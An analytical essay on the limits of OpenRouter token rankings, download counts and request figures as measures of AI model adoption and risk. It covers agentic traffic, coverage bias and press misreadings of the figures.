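# Model routing traffic, token volumes and download counts as evidence of AI adoption and risk

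## What routing platforms, token counts and downloads record

A routing platform gives customers one connection to many AI models and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. The leading one, OpenRouter, ranks models by the amount of text they process for its customers and publishes the rankings. Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for others to download, publishes each model's download count. Government agencies, economists and newspapers cite both sets of figures as evidence of which AI models are spreading, and sometimes of which ones deserve attention on safety grounds. The figures appeal to them partly because they cover competing companies side by side. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most AI developers publish research only on their own customers, which makes it difficult to compare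 companies.

These rankings usually count tokens. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and companies that sell access to models quote prices per million tokens. Demirer and colleagues distinguish four kinds on a typical bill. Prompt tokens are the text the customer sends, and completion tokens are the text the model writes back. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working before the answer. Cached input, usually the cheapest kind, is text the model has recently processed and can reuse. Completion tokens cost more than prompt tokens because a model takes in a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer one token at a time. A token total measures how much text was processed regardless of its purpose, so a thousand tokens of a translated novel count the same as a thousand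 tokens of malicious code.

Models are either open-weight or closed. The developer of an open-weight model releases its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM are Chinese families of open-weight models, and OpenAI has released one called gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is available only through services that its developer controls or licenses. This affects who can sell a model. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models on OpenRouter in late 2025 had a single seller, typically the developer, while 14 open-weight models each had ten or more.

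### The path of a request

Suppose a small company has an app that summarises contracts. When a user uploads a contract, the app sends OpenRouter the text, an instruction, the name of a model and a key that identifies the company's account. The app sends these through an application programming interface (API), a standard format in which one program sends requests to another. Economists therefore call OpenRouter an API aggregator.

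OpenRouter then chooses an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own hardware and sells access to it. Many closed models have only one provider, but a popular open-weight model may have a dozen. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the company compares providers on their effective price after accounting for cached input, their speed, the wait before the first words arrive, how often they fail or reject requests, and whether their instructions to outside tools are well formed. OpenRouter assigns each request by a weighted random draw, with most of the traffic shared among the providers close to the best. If the chosen provider fails, OpenRouter tries another. Later requests in the same conversation go to the same provider as long as it still has the earlier text in its cache.

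The provider runs the model and returns a summary along with the number of tokens it processed. OpenRouter calculates the cost, deducts it from the company's prepaid credits and passes the summary back to the app. OpenRouter says it adds nothing to the provider's price but charges a 5.5 percent fee when customers buy credits. Customers get one account, one bill and an automatic switch to another provider when one fails.

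OpenRouter keeps a short record of each request, with the time, the model and the token counts. It does not store the text unless the customer agrees to this in exchange for a 1 percent discount. Its figures on what people use models for come from a random sample of requests, which it sorts into categories such as programming, translation and health. The ordinary record of the contract summary would therefore show how many tokens an account sent, to which model and when, but not whether a lawyer in Lagos or a student in Lyon uploaded the contract, or whether anyone read the result.

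A request to a model may come from software rather than a person. In agentic traffic, software calls a model repeatedly to finish a task, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and it often resends earlier files and results at every step. One programming job can generate hundreds of requests. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) attributes 79 percent of the platform's tokens in November 2026 to accounts that behave like agents, though those accounts made only 21 percent of the requests.

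### Other ways to reach a model

Questions typed into ChatGPT's website or app go directly to OpenAI and never pass through a routing platform, so outsiders have to estimate this kind of use by other means. RAND (2026), for example, estimated that monthly visits to the websites of major American and Chinese chatbots rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. Visits can't be converted into tokens at a fixed rate, because a visit may involve one short question or an afternoon's work.

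A company that builds software can also open an account with a developer such as Anthropic and send requests directly to it, and the developer then holds the record. If the company instead buys access through Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which sell the use of AI models alongside storage and computing power, the cloud company holds the record. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, were able to compare Azure's records with OpenRouter's. OpenRouter also sends traffic to cloud companies as inference providers, so two identical requests could run in the same Microsoft data centre while only one of them appears in OpenRouter's figures.

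Running a model from downloaded weights leaves the fewest records of its use. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without sending requests to Z.ai or any other company that hosts the model. Hugging Face can count a download like this one, but not the tokens the model later processes. The downloaded copy might be used for a week of tests or to serve a million paying customers, since inference providers can also start by downloading the weights.

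Some people download weights for reasons that have little to do with price. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular task) and examining a model's internal workings mostly require the weights. Fine-tuning produces an altered version of the original, called a derivative model, which its maker may publish on Hugging Face. The number of derivatives has also become a measure of popularity. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cites more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models as evidence of worldwide uptake.

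### Who relies on the figures

CAISI has a formal duty to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists under the office's new, longer name. In September 2025, CAISI cited growth of nearly 1,000 percent in downloads of DeepSeek's models since January as evidence that their adoption had greatly increased, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Three months later, it judged that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had not spread widely. A month after release, the model had a tenth of the Hugging Face downloads that DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth of those of gpt-oss, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. OpenRouter reports that CAISI has also used routing data, citing 97.5 million requests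 on the platform within four weeks as a measure of how far a model had spread.

Economists use the same data to study how the market works. Demirer and colleagues collected OpenRouter's public pages, some of them from the Internet Archive, and built a daily record of prices and tokens for several hundred models. They estimated that price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity used for a one percent change in price, was slightly above one, and found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, many of them at young companies, and the researchers caution that the mix of uses on the platform probably does not match that of AI use in general.

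Newspapers have been less careful and have reported OpenRouter data as global usage. The News International, a Pakistani daily, based *Chinese AI models overtake ChatGPT, Google’s Gemini in global usage* (2026) on OpenRouter data in June 2026. China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026), published in September, also used OpenRouter as its only source of usage figures, though it quoted a researcher, Zhong Xinlong, who cautioned that usage is not necessarily technological leadership or commercial success. In the Global Times, Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) went further and presented OpenRouter's total for one week, 172 trillion tokens, as the amount that "AI models worldwide processed". Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports the same weekly comparison but names the platform in its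 headline. OpenRouter's own *LLM Rankings* warns that its tables describe traffic through the platform, "not the whole market", and that a token total is not a count of requests, users or money spent.

### Three questions

Claims of this kind tend to merge three separate questions: which models people use most, which models could do the most harm, and which models people will use most next year. CAISI's announcement on DeepSeek, for instance, reports security weaknesses and rising downloads together, and a reader may easily take the downloads as a measure of how much the weaknesses matter. Luong infers future use from present use when she describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvement, which leads to further adoption. Either inference may be sound, but each needs evidence beyond the count.

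Even for present use, "most used" can refer to tokens, requests, people or money. An agent that rereads its own files all night may consume more tokens than an office of people using chatbots. The right unit depends on the purpose. Token counts are useful to a company planning data centres, while a health ministry worried about bad medical advice would rather know how many people ask chatbots health questions.

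Harm depends on what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and who is using it. A model can be highly capable without being popular. CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but found in the same evaluation that few people had downloaded it. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tests that involved writing software to exploit security flaws, and noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. Both points would hold even if GLM-5.2 had only fifty users. The number of users matters more for harms that accumulate with every conversation than for harms that require only one capable person with bad intentions.

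Past turnover is a reason for caution in predicting next year. Demirer and colleagues observed in December 2025 that the ten leading models on OpenRouter had held just 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and that none of them had existed ten months earlier. They also reported that open-weight models had less than 30 percent of tokens and that their share had been falling since August. Extending that trend by a year would have predicted a further decline, but in the week of November 23, 2026, open-weight models had 78 percent, by OpenRouter's figures.

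### What a stand-in measure needs

Nobody outside the companies can observe the total use of every model, so token shares and downloads serve as stand-ins for it. Researchers who study how businesses use AI face a similar difficulty. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that different AI datasets can lead to different conclusions because they capture different things, such as invention or use. A good stand-in must have a known, stable relation to the quantity it represents and be resistant to manipulation.

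If a model's total use is U and a fraction c of it, the coverage rate, passes through the platform, the platform records c × U. The model's published share is its c × U divided by the sum of c × U over all models. This equals its true share of total use only if c is the same for every model or the differences happen to cancel out. Suppose there are only two models. People use model A for 900 trillion tokens a week, of which 2 percent pass through the platform, and model B for 100 trillion, of which 30 percent do. The platform records 18 trillion tokens for A and 30 trillion for B, so B has 62.5 percent of the published total but only 10 percent of all use. If both coverage rates are known, dividing each count by its rate recovers the true figures. If they are unknown, readers cannot tell from the published shares alone which model is used more.

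Claims about growth are easier to support than claims about size because the coverage rate has to be steady but need not be known. If A's count doubles from 18 to 36 trillion, its total use may have doubled, or its total use may have stayed the same while coverage rose from 2 to 4 percent. A steady coverage rate rules out the second explanation. A source can therefore be a poor guide to the amount of use and still a fair guide to how fast it is growing. But a rate measured carefully in one year is of little help in the next if customers have meanwhile moved to or from the platform. Claims about harm would instead depend on the relation between the amount of use and the resulting damage, which would also have to hold from one model to the next.

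Once people act on a count, others may try to manipulate it. Demirer and colleagues call OpenRouter's rankings influential, and a developer whose model ranks near the top gets free publicity. Software can inflate counts by sending requests or repeating downloads when nobody wants the result. How easily a count can be manipulated depends on how much false entries cost, who pays for them, and whether the company that publishes the count can detect and remove them.

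## How requests become a published share

Every published share starts with the token counts of single requests. OpenRouter's documentation page *Usage Accounting* gives a sample record with 194 input tokens (the prompt) and 2 output tokens (the completion), for a total of 196. The input count includes tokens read from the cache at a discount, and the output count includes reasoning tokens, which are the model's intermediate working. The total therefore counts a cached token the same as a new one, and a reasoning token the same as a token of the answer.

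Anyone who adds up token records from several companies has to check whether each company's input count includes cached tokens. According to *Usage*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, some providers include them in that count while others report them only in separate fields. Adding cached tokens to an input count that already includes them counts them twice, so a 100,000-token prompt with 90,000 tokens in the cache would be counted as 190,000.

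Models also divide text into tokens differently. One model's tokenizer, the program that divides the text, might split a contract into 10,000 tokens and another's into 12,500, so the second model's input count would be 25 percent higher for the same document. OpenRouter publishes the counts as each provider reports them, and cautions users of its public dataset that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable. This affects comparisons between developers more than measures of growth in a single model's use, because a model's tokenizer normally stays the same.

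### From counts to rankings

OpenRouter adds up each model's input and output tokens by day and ranks models on their totals for the latest day, week or month. According to OpenRouter's notes on the method, it first removes requests that a user or app keeps private. It also ranks the variants of a model separately, which can change which model ranks first. In the ranking with data to September 6, 2026, Tencent's Hy4 preview led with 14.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V4 Flash appeared as two variants, with 12.4 trillion and 5.19 trillion tokens. Counted as one model, it would have led with about 17.6 trillion.

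A developer's total is the sum over its models, and a country's total is the sum over its developers. "Chinese tokens" in a news report are therefore tokens processed by models from Chinese companies, wherever the customers and servers are. Researchers also choose which developers count as Chinese, and Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, included those in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They located customers separately, by billing address, and acknowledged that a large company may pay in one country for use in several. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 percent of weekly tokens in their data, but only about 5 percent of all tokens were in simplified Chinese, so most of the text these models handled was probably in other languages.

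### Why agents add tokens faster than tasks

Agents resend earlier files and results because the model retains nothing between requests, so the platform counts the same text again at every step.

Suppose an agent repairs a faulty file in 20 steps. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 500 tokens written by the model and 1,500 returned by its tools. Each request includes the full history, so the first has 10,000 input tokens, the second has 12,000 and the twentieth has 48,000. In total, the input comes to 580,000 tokens and the output to 10,000. The platform records 590,000 tokens for one repaired file, although the agent has handled fewer than 50,000 tokens of distinct text.

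An agent that starts with C tokens, adds d tokens per step and takes n steps sends nC + dn(n − 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If a better model repaired the same file in ten steps, it would send 195,000 tokens, a third as many, so a ranking by tokens would put the less efficient model first.

Caching makes rereading cheaper but doesn't reduce the token count. Over the past year, OpenRouter's customers paid nearly 8 times as much for an uncached input token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for an output token. If the cache holds everything the agent has already sent, 532,000 of the 590,000 tokens in the example, or 90 percent, are cached. At those relative prices, cached tokens account for less than half of the bill. The 10,000 output tokens are under 2 percent of the tokens but about 23 percent of the bill.

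Actual agentic traffic looks similar. Input made up 99 percent of it on OpenRouter in October 2026. *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), puts the cached part at nearly 70 percent for the average agentic request and more than 85 percent when all the tokens are pooled. Both figures can be right if the longest requests, which weigh most in the pooled figure, also have the largest share of repeated text.

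Token volume on OpenRouter has grown much faster than the number of requests. In the week to December 6, 2026, OpenRouter handled 235 trillion tokens and 8.16 billion text requests, about seven times as many requests as a year earlier, according to 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio. *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese edition of Yicai, gives a total of 6.18 trillion tokens for the week of December 1, 2025, so token volume grew about 38-fold.

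### OpenRouter's two annual studies

OpenRouter has published two large studies of its own traffic. The first, by Aubakirova and colleagues from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens, and most of its analysis concerns the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers worked from OpenRouter's request records, which did not include the text of prompts or responses. To identify tasks, they used OpenRouter's category labels, which came from running about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses through a Google text classifier.

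Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study period. Roleplay, which includes interactive fiction and chats with invented characters, made up about 52 percent of the tokens of open-weight models. Open-weight models had reached about a third of all tokens, and the researchers thought their share had settled at roughly 30 percent. The task labels are the weakest part of the study, because the classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. That may be enough to recognise a request for a bedtime story, but the opening of a long agentic request may contain only standing instructions.

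The second study covers 3,130 trillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 through November 2026, or about 15,000 tokens per request. The platform had processed 127 trillion tokens in the previous 12 months, so token volume rose about 25-fold, while spending rose 9-fold. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 percent in the week of December 1, 2025, to 73 percent in the week of November 9, 2026, and 78 percent two weeks later. Nearly half of the year's tokens came in the last eight full weeks, so a share calculated over the whole year would give those weeks about as much weight as the other ten months.

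The study's weekly totals differ from those that journalists take from the public rankings. For the week of November 9, the study gives 182 trillion tokens, while 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, gives 194 trillion. For the week of December 1, 2025, the study gives 5.4 trillion, compared with a reported 6.18 trillion. These differences matter little when traffic has grown 40-fold, but they are as large as many of the weekly changes that make headlines, so both figures in a growth rate should come from the same series.

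### How OpenRouter identifies agents

OpenRouter cannot tell from a request whether a person or a program sent it, so it infers this from behaviour. Each month, its classifier gives each API key, which identifies a customer's account, a score from 0 to 1 that combines seven weighted signals. The signals include how often the model calls tools, how many tools the requests make available, how much time passes between requests and how many turns the exchanges have. OpenRouter labels a key agentic if it scores 0.5 or higher, human if it scores below 0.25 and mixed if it scores in between.

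In October 2026, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation and human keys averaged 6. Agentic keys used a tool in 80 percent of requests and human keys in 1 percent. The median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agentic keys and 47 seconds for human keys. These differences do not independently confirm that the labels are right, because the score used to assign them already includes tool use, timing and turns.

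Each label applies to a whole key, so if a company runs a help-desk chatbot and a coding agent under the same key, all the traffic receives one label. OpenRouter also notes that a person may be closely supervising an agentic key. The label therefore does not show whether software is acting unattended, which people concerned about safety often want to know.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses a different definition. It classifies each request separately and counts it as agentic if the model called an external tool. In the OpenRouter records it analyzes, which cover 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 through April 2026, the agentic share rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half of all tokens by the end of the period. A chatbot request that looks up the weather would count as agentic even if its key had a low score. The last step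 of a coding job, in which the agent only writes a summary, would not count, although OpenRouter's method would probably include it. Because the two methods can classify the same request differently, their figures should not be combined in one time series.

By OpenRouter's method, the agentic share of tokens rose from 19 percent in December 2025 to 79 percent in November 2026. In November 2026, agentic keys accounted for 21 percent of requests and 54 percent of spend. These shares imply that the average request from an agentic key contained about 14 times as many tokens as the average request from other keys and cost about 4.4 times as much. The average cost per token was therefore about a third as much for agentic keys as for other keys.

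Prices that OpenRouter reports directly also show that a fixed conversion from tokens to money would have failed within the year. In early January, a million tokens cost an average of $1.00 on agentic keys and $0.82 on human keys. In the week of November 9, the averages were $0.12 and $0.41.

None of these figures is the percentage of users that are agents. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) notes that the previous month's figure is the share of tokens that passed through agentic keys, not the share of keys labeled agentic. A few very active keys could produce most of the tokens.

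### Comparing token share with spend share

Open-weight models accounted for 73 to 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the money. These two shares are enough to estimate how many times more a closed-model token cost on average, without knowing the platform's total spending.

Let w be the open-weight share of tokens and c the closed share of spend. The average price of a closed-model token is proportional to c/(1 − w), and that of an open-weight token to (1 − c)/w. Dividing the first by the second gives

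price ratio = [c/(1 − c)] × [w/(1 − w)].

Closed models had slightly less than three-quarters of spend. Rounding that up to 75% gives them 3 times the spend of open-weight models. If open-weight models had 73% of tokens, a closed-model token cost on average 3 × 0.73/0.27, or about 8.1, times as much as an open-weight token. If they had 78%, it cost about 10.6 times as much. The true ratios are slightly lower because the spend share was rounded up.

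This ratio compares the average prices customers paid for the tokens they used, and they may have used the two groups of models for different work. A customer who sends long, repetitive agentic jobs to open-weight models will pay a low average price partly because much of the input is cached. Free models also lower the open-weight average if their tokens are included in the total. Demirer and colleagues' earlier estimate, that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less, compared models with similar test scores, so it measures something different. The similarity between that tenfold difference and the 8- to 11-fold difference here may be partly a coincidence.

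The contrast is just as strong for individual models. In the week to November 22, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, about 31 percent. 刘 reports that writing code accounted for 16.2 percent of all spending on the platform, and that the same model came sixth in this category with 5.2 percent of the money. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 22 percent. Ranking models by tokens would therefore have misidentified the one companies rely on most for programming.

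### The weekly ranking of China and the United States

Every Monday, Chinese news organisations add up the tokens processed by the leading models on OpenRouter by country and report which country is ahead. Yicai Global reported that Chinese models processed 111.16 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, against 19.21 trillion for American models. These figures cover only the nine most-used models, six Chinese and three American. The platform's total was 210 trillion, so the other 79.6 trillion tokens, or 38 percent, came from models outside the list, which were not assigned to a country.

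Country figures may include only the models on a ranking list, which is easy to miss when a report gives only the two country figures. DoNews' *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席*, a Chinese news brief about the week of November 2, states that its country figures include only models on the list. Chu's Global Times article about the week of October 5 gives 86.74 trillion and 18.97 trillion as the tokens of Chinese and American models, without that qualification. Together they make up 61 percent of the 172 trillion total in the same article. Models from the rest of the world could hardly have accounted for the other 39 percent, so the two figures almost certainly leave out some Chinese or American models.

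The ranking still has some value despite the unassigned tokens, because readers can work out how much those tokens could change it. The Chinese share is lowest if none of them went to Chinese models, and the American share is highest if all of them went to American models.

| Week (2026) | Platform total (trillion tokens) | Chinese models on list | US models on list | Unassigned | Lowest possible Chinese share | Highest possible US share | Source |
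|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 5–11 | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 39% | 50.4% | 49.6% | Chu |
| November 16–22 | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 38% | 52.9% | 47.1% | Yicai Global |
| November 23–29 | 252 | 165.94 | 18.27 | 27% | 65.8% | 34.2% | 刘 |
| November 30–December 6 | 235 | 135.43 | 21.26 | 33% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 央广网 |

Chinese models processed more of OpenRouter's tokens than American models in all four weeks, even if all the unassigned tokens went to American models, although in that case the October lead was very small. In the week to November 29, the Chinese models on the list processed 9 times as many tokens as the American ones, a ratio Yicai put in its headline. But the ratio for the whole platform could have been anywhere from about 1.9 to 12.8, depending on where the unassigned tokens went.

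OpenRouter's own study allows a rough estimate of where in that range the Chinese lead fell. Closed models had 22 percent of tokens that week, or about 55 trillion. If most of those went to American companies, the American total was well above the 18.27 trillion on the list, and the Chinese lead was probably closer to three or four to one. This is approximate because some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open-weight.

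The cut-off also affects growth rates. Yicai's reports listed nine models for the week to November 22 and ten for the week to November 29. 刘 allowed for this by recalculating the earlier Chinese total as 114.86 trillion, and reported growth of 44.5 percent. 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026), an AI-generated item on a Chinese financial website based on third-party data, gives 49.28 percent for the same two weeks. That is exactly the increase from the old nine-model total of 111.16 trillion to the new ten-model total.

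Even when the list has a fixed number of places, a country's total can change because a model enters or leaves it. The recalculation implies that the tenth model had about 3.7 trillion tokens. If an American model of that size slipped to eleventh place, the reported American total would fall by almost a fifth, even if the model's usage had barely changed. The reported American total fell by 32 percent in the week of November 2 and rose by almost 30 percent in the week of November 16, and some of this movement may have come from changes in the list. Journalists could avoid most of the problem by using OpenRouter's public dataset, which lists the top 50 models for each day and combines all the others in a single row.

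The Chinese lead in tokens disappears when usage is counted in requests. 央广网 reports that in the week to December 6, four American developers received 46.9 percent of text requests and four Chinese developers received 43.9 percent. These shares cover whole companies, while the token figures cover only ten models. That difference explains part of the contrast, but it cannot explain all of it, because American models had at most 42.4 percent of tokens that week. The order in requests is less certain than the order in tokens, because developers outside the eight received 9.2 percent of requests, which is more than the difference between the American and Chinese shares.

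### Which unit answers which question

Token counts are suited to measuring how much text models process. Estimates of hardware load should count cached input separately, because reusing it takes less computation than processing it for the first time. Token counts are a poor measure of how much work models complete, as the agent in the earlier example shows.

Request counts measure how often people or programs call a model, and CAISI has used them as a sign of adoption. Counting requests keeps very long prompts from dominating the result, but it only partly corrects for agents inflating the total, since a job with 20 steps still counts as 20 requests. A count of finished tasks would be better for many purposes, but it can't be worked out from tokens or requests.

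Spending figures show which developers can earn an income from their models and which work customers consider worth paying for. They give little weight to cheap models, however many people use them, and none to free ones. They may also leave out customers who use OpenRouter with their own account at a provider. Aubakirova and colleagues excluded such traffic from their cost figures.

Of these measures, the number of customers best shows how widely a model has spread, which is why Borri and colleagues tracked active users alongside tokens and dollars. The average account in their data used more than five models, and 70 percent of accounts used models from at least two companies, so the customer shares of all models add up to far more than 100 percent. An account counts as one customer whether it belongs to a single hobbyist or to an app with a million users.

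## Whose use a routing platform misses

Whether a ranking counts tokens, requests, dollars or customers, it covers only the requests that customers send through the platform. The missing traffic causes sampling bias unless the platform carries the same fraction of every model's use. Customers have stronger reasons to route some models' traffic than others', and the fractions may differ by a factor of ten.

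### How unequal coverage distorts shares

A published share can be written in terms of true shares, because total use appears in both parts of the fraction and cancels out. If S is a model's true share of all use and c is its coverage rate, then

observed share = (S × c) / Σ(S × c).

Suppose a closed model has 80 percent of real use and an open-weight model has the other 20 percent. Customers send 0.5 percent of the closed model's traffic through a routing platform and 5 percent of the open-weight model's. Out of every 1,000 trillion tokens used, the platform records 4 trillion from the closed model and 10 trillion from the open-weight model. The closed model therefore has 29 percent of the platform's traffic, and the open-weight model has 71 percent.

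With only two models, the formula reduces to

observed ratio = true ratio × relative coverage,

where each ratio is open-weight use divided by closed use, and relative coverage is the open-weight coverage rate divided by the closed one. In the example, 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. A platform that carried half of all AI use could still put the two models in the wrong order, and one that carried a thousandth could get the order right. A larger sample doesn't help. OpenRouter's 3,130 trillion tokens make random error negligible but leave sampling bias as large as it was.

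The same relation applies to trends. Between two dates, the growth factor of the observed ratio equals the growth factor of the true ratio multiplied by that of relative coverage. A trend in shares is therefore reliable only if relative coverage stays constant, though both coverage rates may rise if they rise in proportion.

OpenRouter's figures for the past year show how much depends on this condition. Open-weight models went from 31 to 78 percent of its tokens, so the ratio of open-weight to closed use rose about eightfold, from 0.45 to 3.5. Suppose open-weight models started the year with 10 percent of all use, on and off the platform. The same OpenRouter figures would then fit a year-end share of 47 percent if the platform's coverage of open-weight use relative to closed use stayed constant, about 30 percent if it doubled, and still 10 percent if it rose eightfold.

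A few companies' decisions can change relative coverage. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) lists the apps that sent the most tokens through OpenRouter in the week before April 11, 2025. Two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, together sent 546 billion, about 30 percent of the platform's traffic, which was then a little over 250 billion tokens a day. Either could have changed the published shares by connecting its users to models another way.

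*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot was negotiating in August 2026 for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host its Kimi K3 model. If customers moved from OpenRouter to those clouds, Kimi's share on OpenRouter would fall even if they used the model as much as before.

### Use that takes other routes

Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, acknowledges that his data leave out chatbot apps such as ChatGPT and some other popular programs. These programs, such as the code editor Cursor, either don't use OpenRouter or don't disclose that they do. The requests that pass through OpenRouter come disproportionately from apps for programming and for chats with invented characters.

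Programming is OpenRouter's largest category, but much of the use of AI for programming doesn't pass through the platform. The AI labs' own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, normally connect to the servers of the lab that makes them. *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that spending on these agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year.

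Large customers of closed models also have a reason to avoid routing platforms. A company that spends $1 million a month on Claude would pay another $55,000 at OpenRouter's standard fee, and it would benefit little from automatic routing because few sellers offer the same model. Routing is more useful for open-weight models with many competing hosts.

Some customers also choose a host because of where it keeps their data. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many users reach Chinese models through paid services such as OpenRouter and Featherless so that their data stays in the United States. Users of American companies' models have less need to do this. These incentives all tend to raise routing platforms' coverage of open-weight models relative to closed ones.

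Private deployment has the opposite effect, because the platform's figures leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own systems. Nolan gives two examples of companies that have built on Chinese weights. Thomson Reuters developed an in-house model from Alibaba's Qwen to take over document-review tasks that had run on Claude. Harvey, which sells software to law firms, trained its own model on top of Kimi K3. A company can move a lot of work from a closed model to an open-weight one in this way without changing OpenRouter's rankings.

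A routing platform also misses small models that people run on their own devices. Aubakirova and colleagues reported that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on the blog of the software company Mozilla.ai, objects that developers design such models to run on ordinary computers. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run them without an outside service. A falling share on OpenRouter could therefore mean that people were losing interest in small models or running more of them on their own computers.

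The objection correctly identifies a gap, but the post gives no figure for its size and says only that wide local use is "highly probable". The post also promotes a Mozilla.ai product that collects usage records from local models, so the company has an interest in persuading readers that existing figures are incomplete.

### The argument over representativeness

A routing platform can list every model and still carry a far larger share of one model's traffic than of another's. In OpenRouter's 2025 study, Aubakirova and colleagues wrote that the platform captures a "representative cross-section" of how developers and end users call models, since it handles requests to a wide array of closed and open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter lists nearly every model available through an API, which supports that premise but doesn't show that the platform's traffic is representative.

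Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, reject the conclusion for their own data. They warn that the market shares they report do not represent the global market, so they concentrate on patterns such as turnover among the leading models.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter data in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of open-weight models, but chose Hugging Face's download records instead. They objected that OpenRouter's selection of models and user base are limited, and that its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere. The paper makes this criticism in one sentence, without figures, and four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face.

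The point about APIs can apply literally to only a few models, because OpenRouter passes requests to companies that mostly sell access themselves. It is more convincing as a matter of degree. A developer in Ohio can open an OpenAI account in minutes but may not want an account with a small company in Shanghai, and OpenRouter is a convenient alternative.

OpenRouter may still be better evidence than a complete record of all use for which models developers pick when switching is easy. Its customers can change models by editing a name in a request, with no new contract or account, so their choices depend less on habit and sales agreements than a large company's do. In its second annual study, OpenRouter describes its data as "a broad, cross-model swath of AI usage", a more modest claim than it made in its first.

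An August commentary in Fortune (2026) called OpenRouter "the closest thing the AI industry has to a Nielsen rating". Nielsen measures US television audiences by recruiting a sample of households that resembles the population and weighting their answers to match it. OpenRouter's customers are self-selected, and its rankings are unweighted.

### The comparison with Azure

Demirer and colleagues could check some of OpenRouter's patterns against records from Microsoft's Azure, which show each customer firm's daily token use by model from July 2023 to June 2025. The researchers expected Azure's customers to include more large, established companies than OpenRouter's.

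Azure also processed roughly four times as many tokens as OpenRouter at the time. Its AI Foundry service, which sells access to individual models, processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025. At the rate Fradkin recorded in April, OpenRouter would have processed about 23 trillion in a quarter.

In both sources, customers do not concentrate on the most capable models. When tokens are ranked by the measured capability of the model they came from, even those at the 90th percentile came from models well below the best available. The finding is more credible because it appears in two different groups of customers.

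Azure and OpenRouter differ in how many models a customer uses. More than half of the firms on Azure used a single model in a given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90 percent of their usage. In Borri and colleagues' data, OpenRouter accounts used more than five models on average. Part of the difference comes from Azure's shorter list of models, and a firm that used one model there may have bought others elsewhere. But OpenRouter probably also attracts people who like to try new models. If so, a new release would gain share faster there than in the market as a whole.

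Azure's records cannot show which developers lead overall, because each platform's leaders depended on which models it sold and to whom. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in that period, while Google and Anthropic together had more than half of OpenRouter's tokens until September 2025.

### Spending, surveys and other gateways

Menlo Ventures' figures allow the most direct comparison between business use of open-weight models and their use on OpenRouter. The firm estimates that open-source models accounted for 19 percent of business use by September 2026, up from 11 percent a year earlier, but only 4 percent of business spending. On OpenRouter in November, open-weight models accounted for 73 to 78 percent of tokens and just over a quarter of spending.

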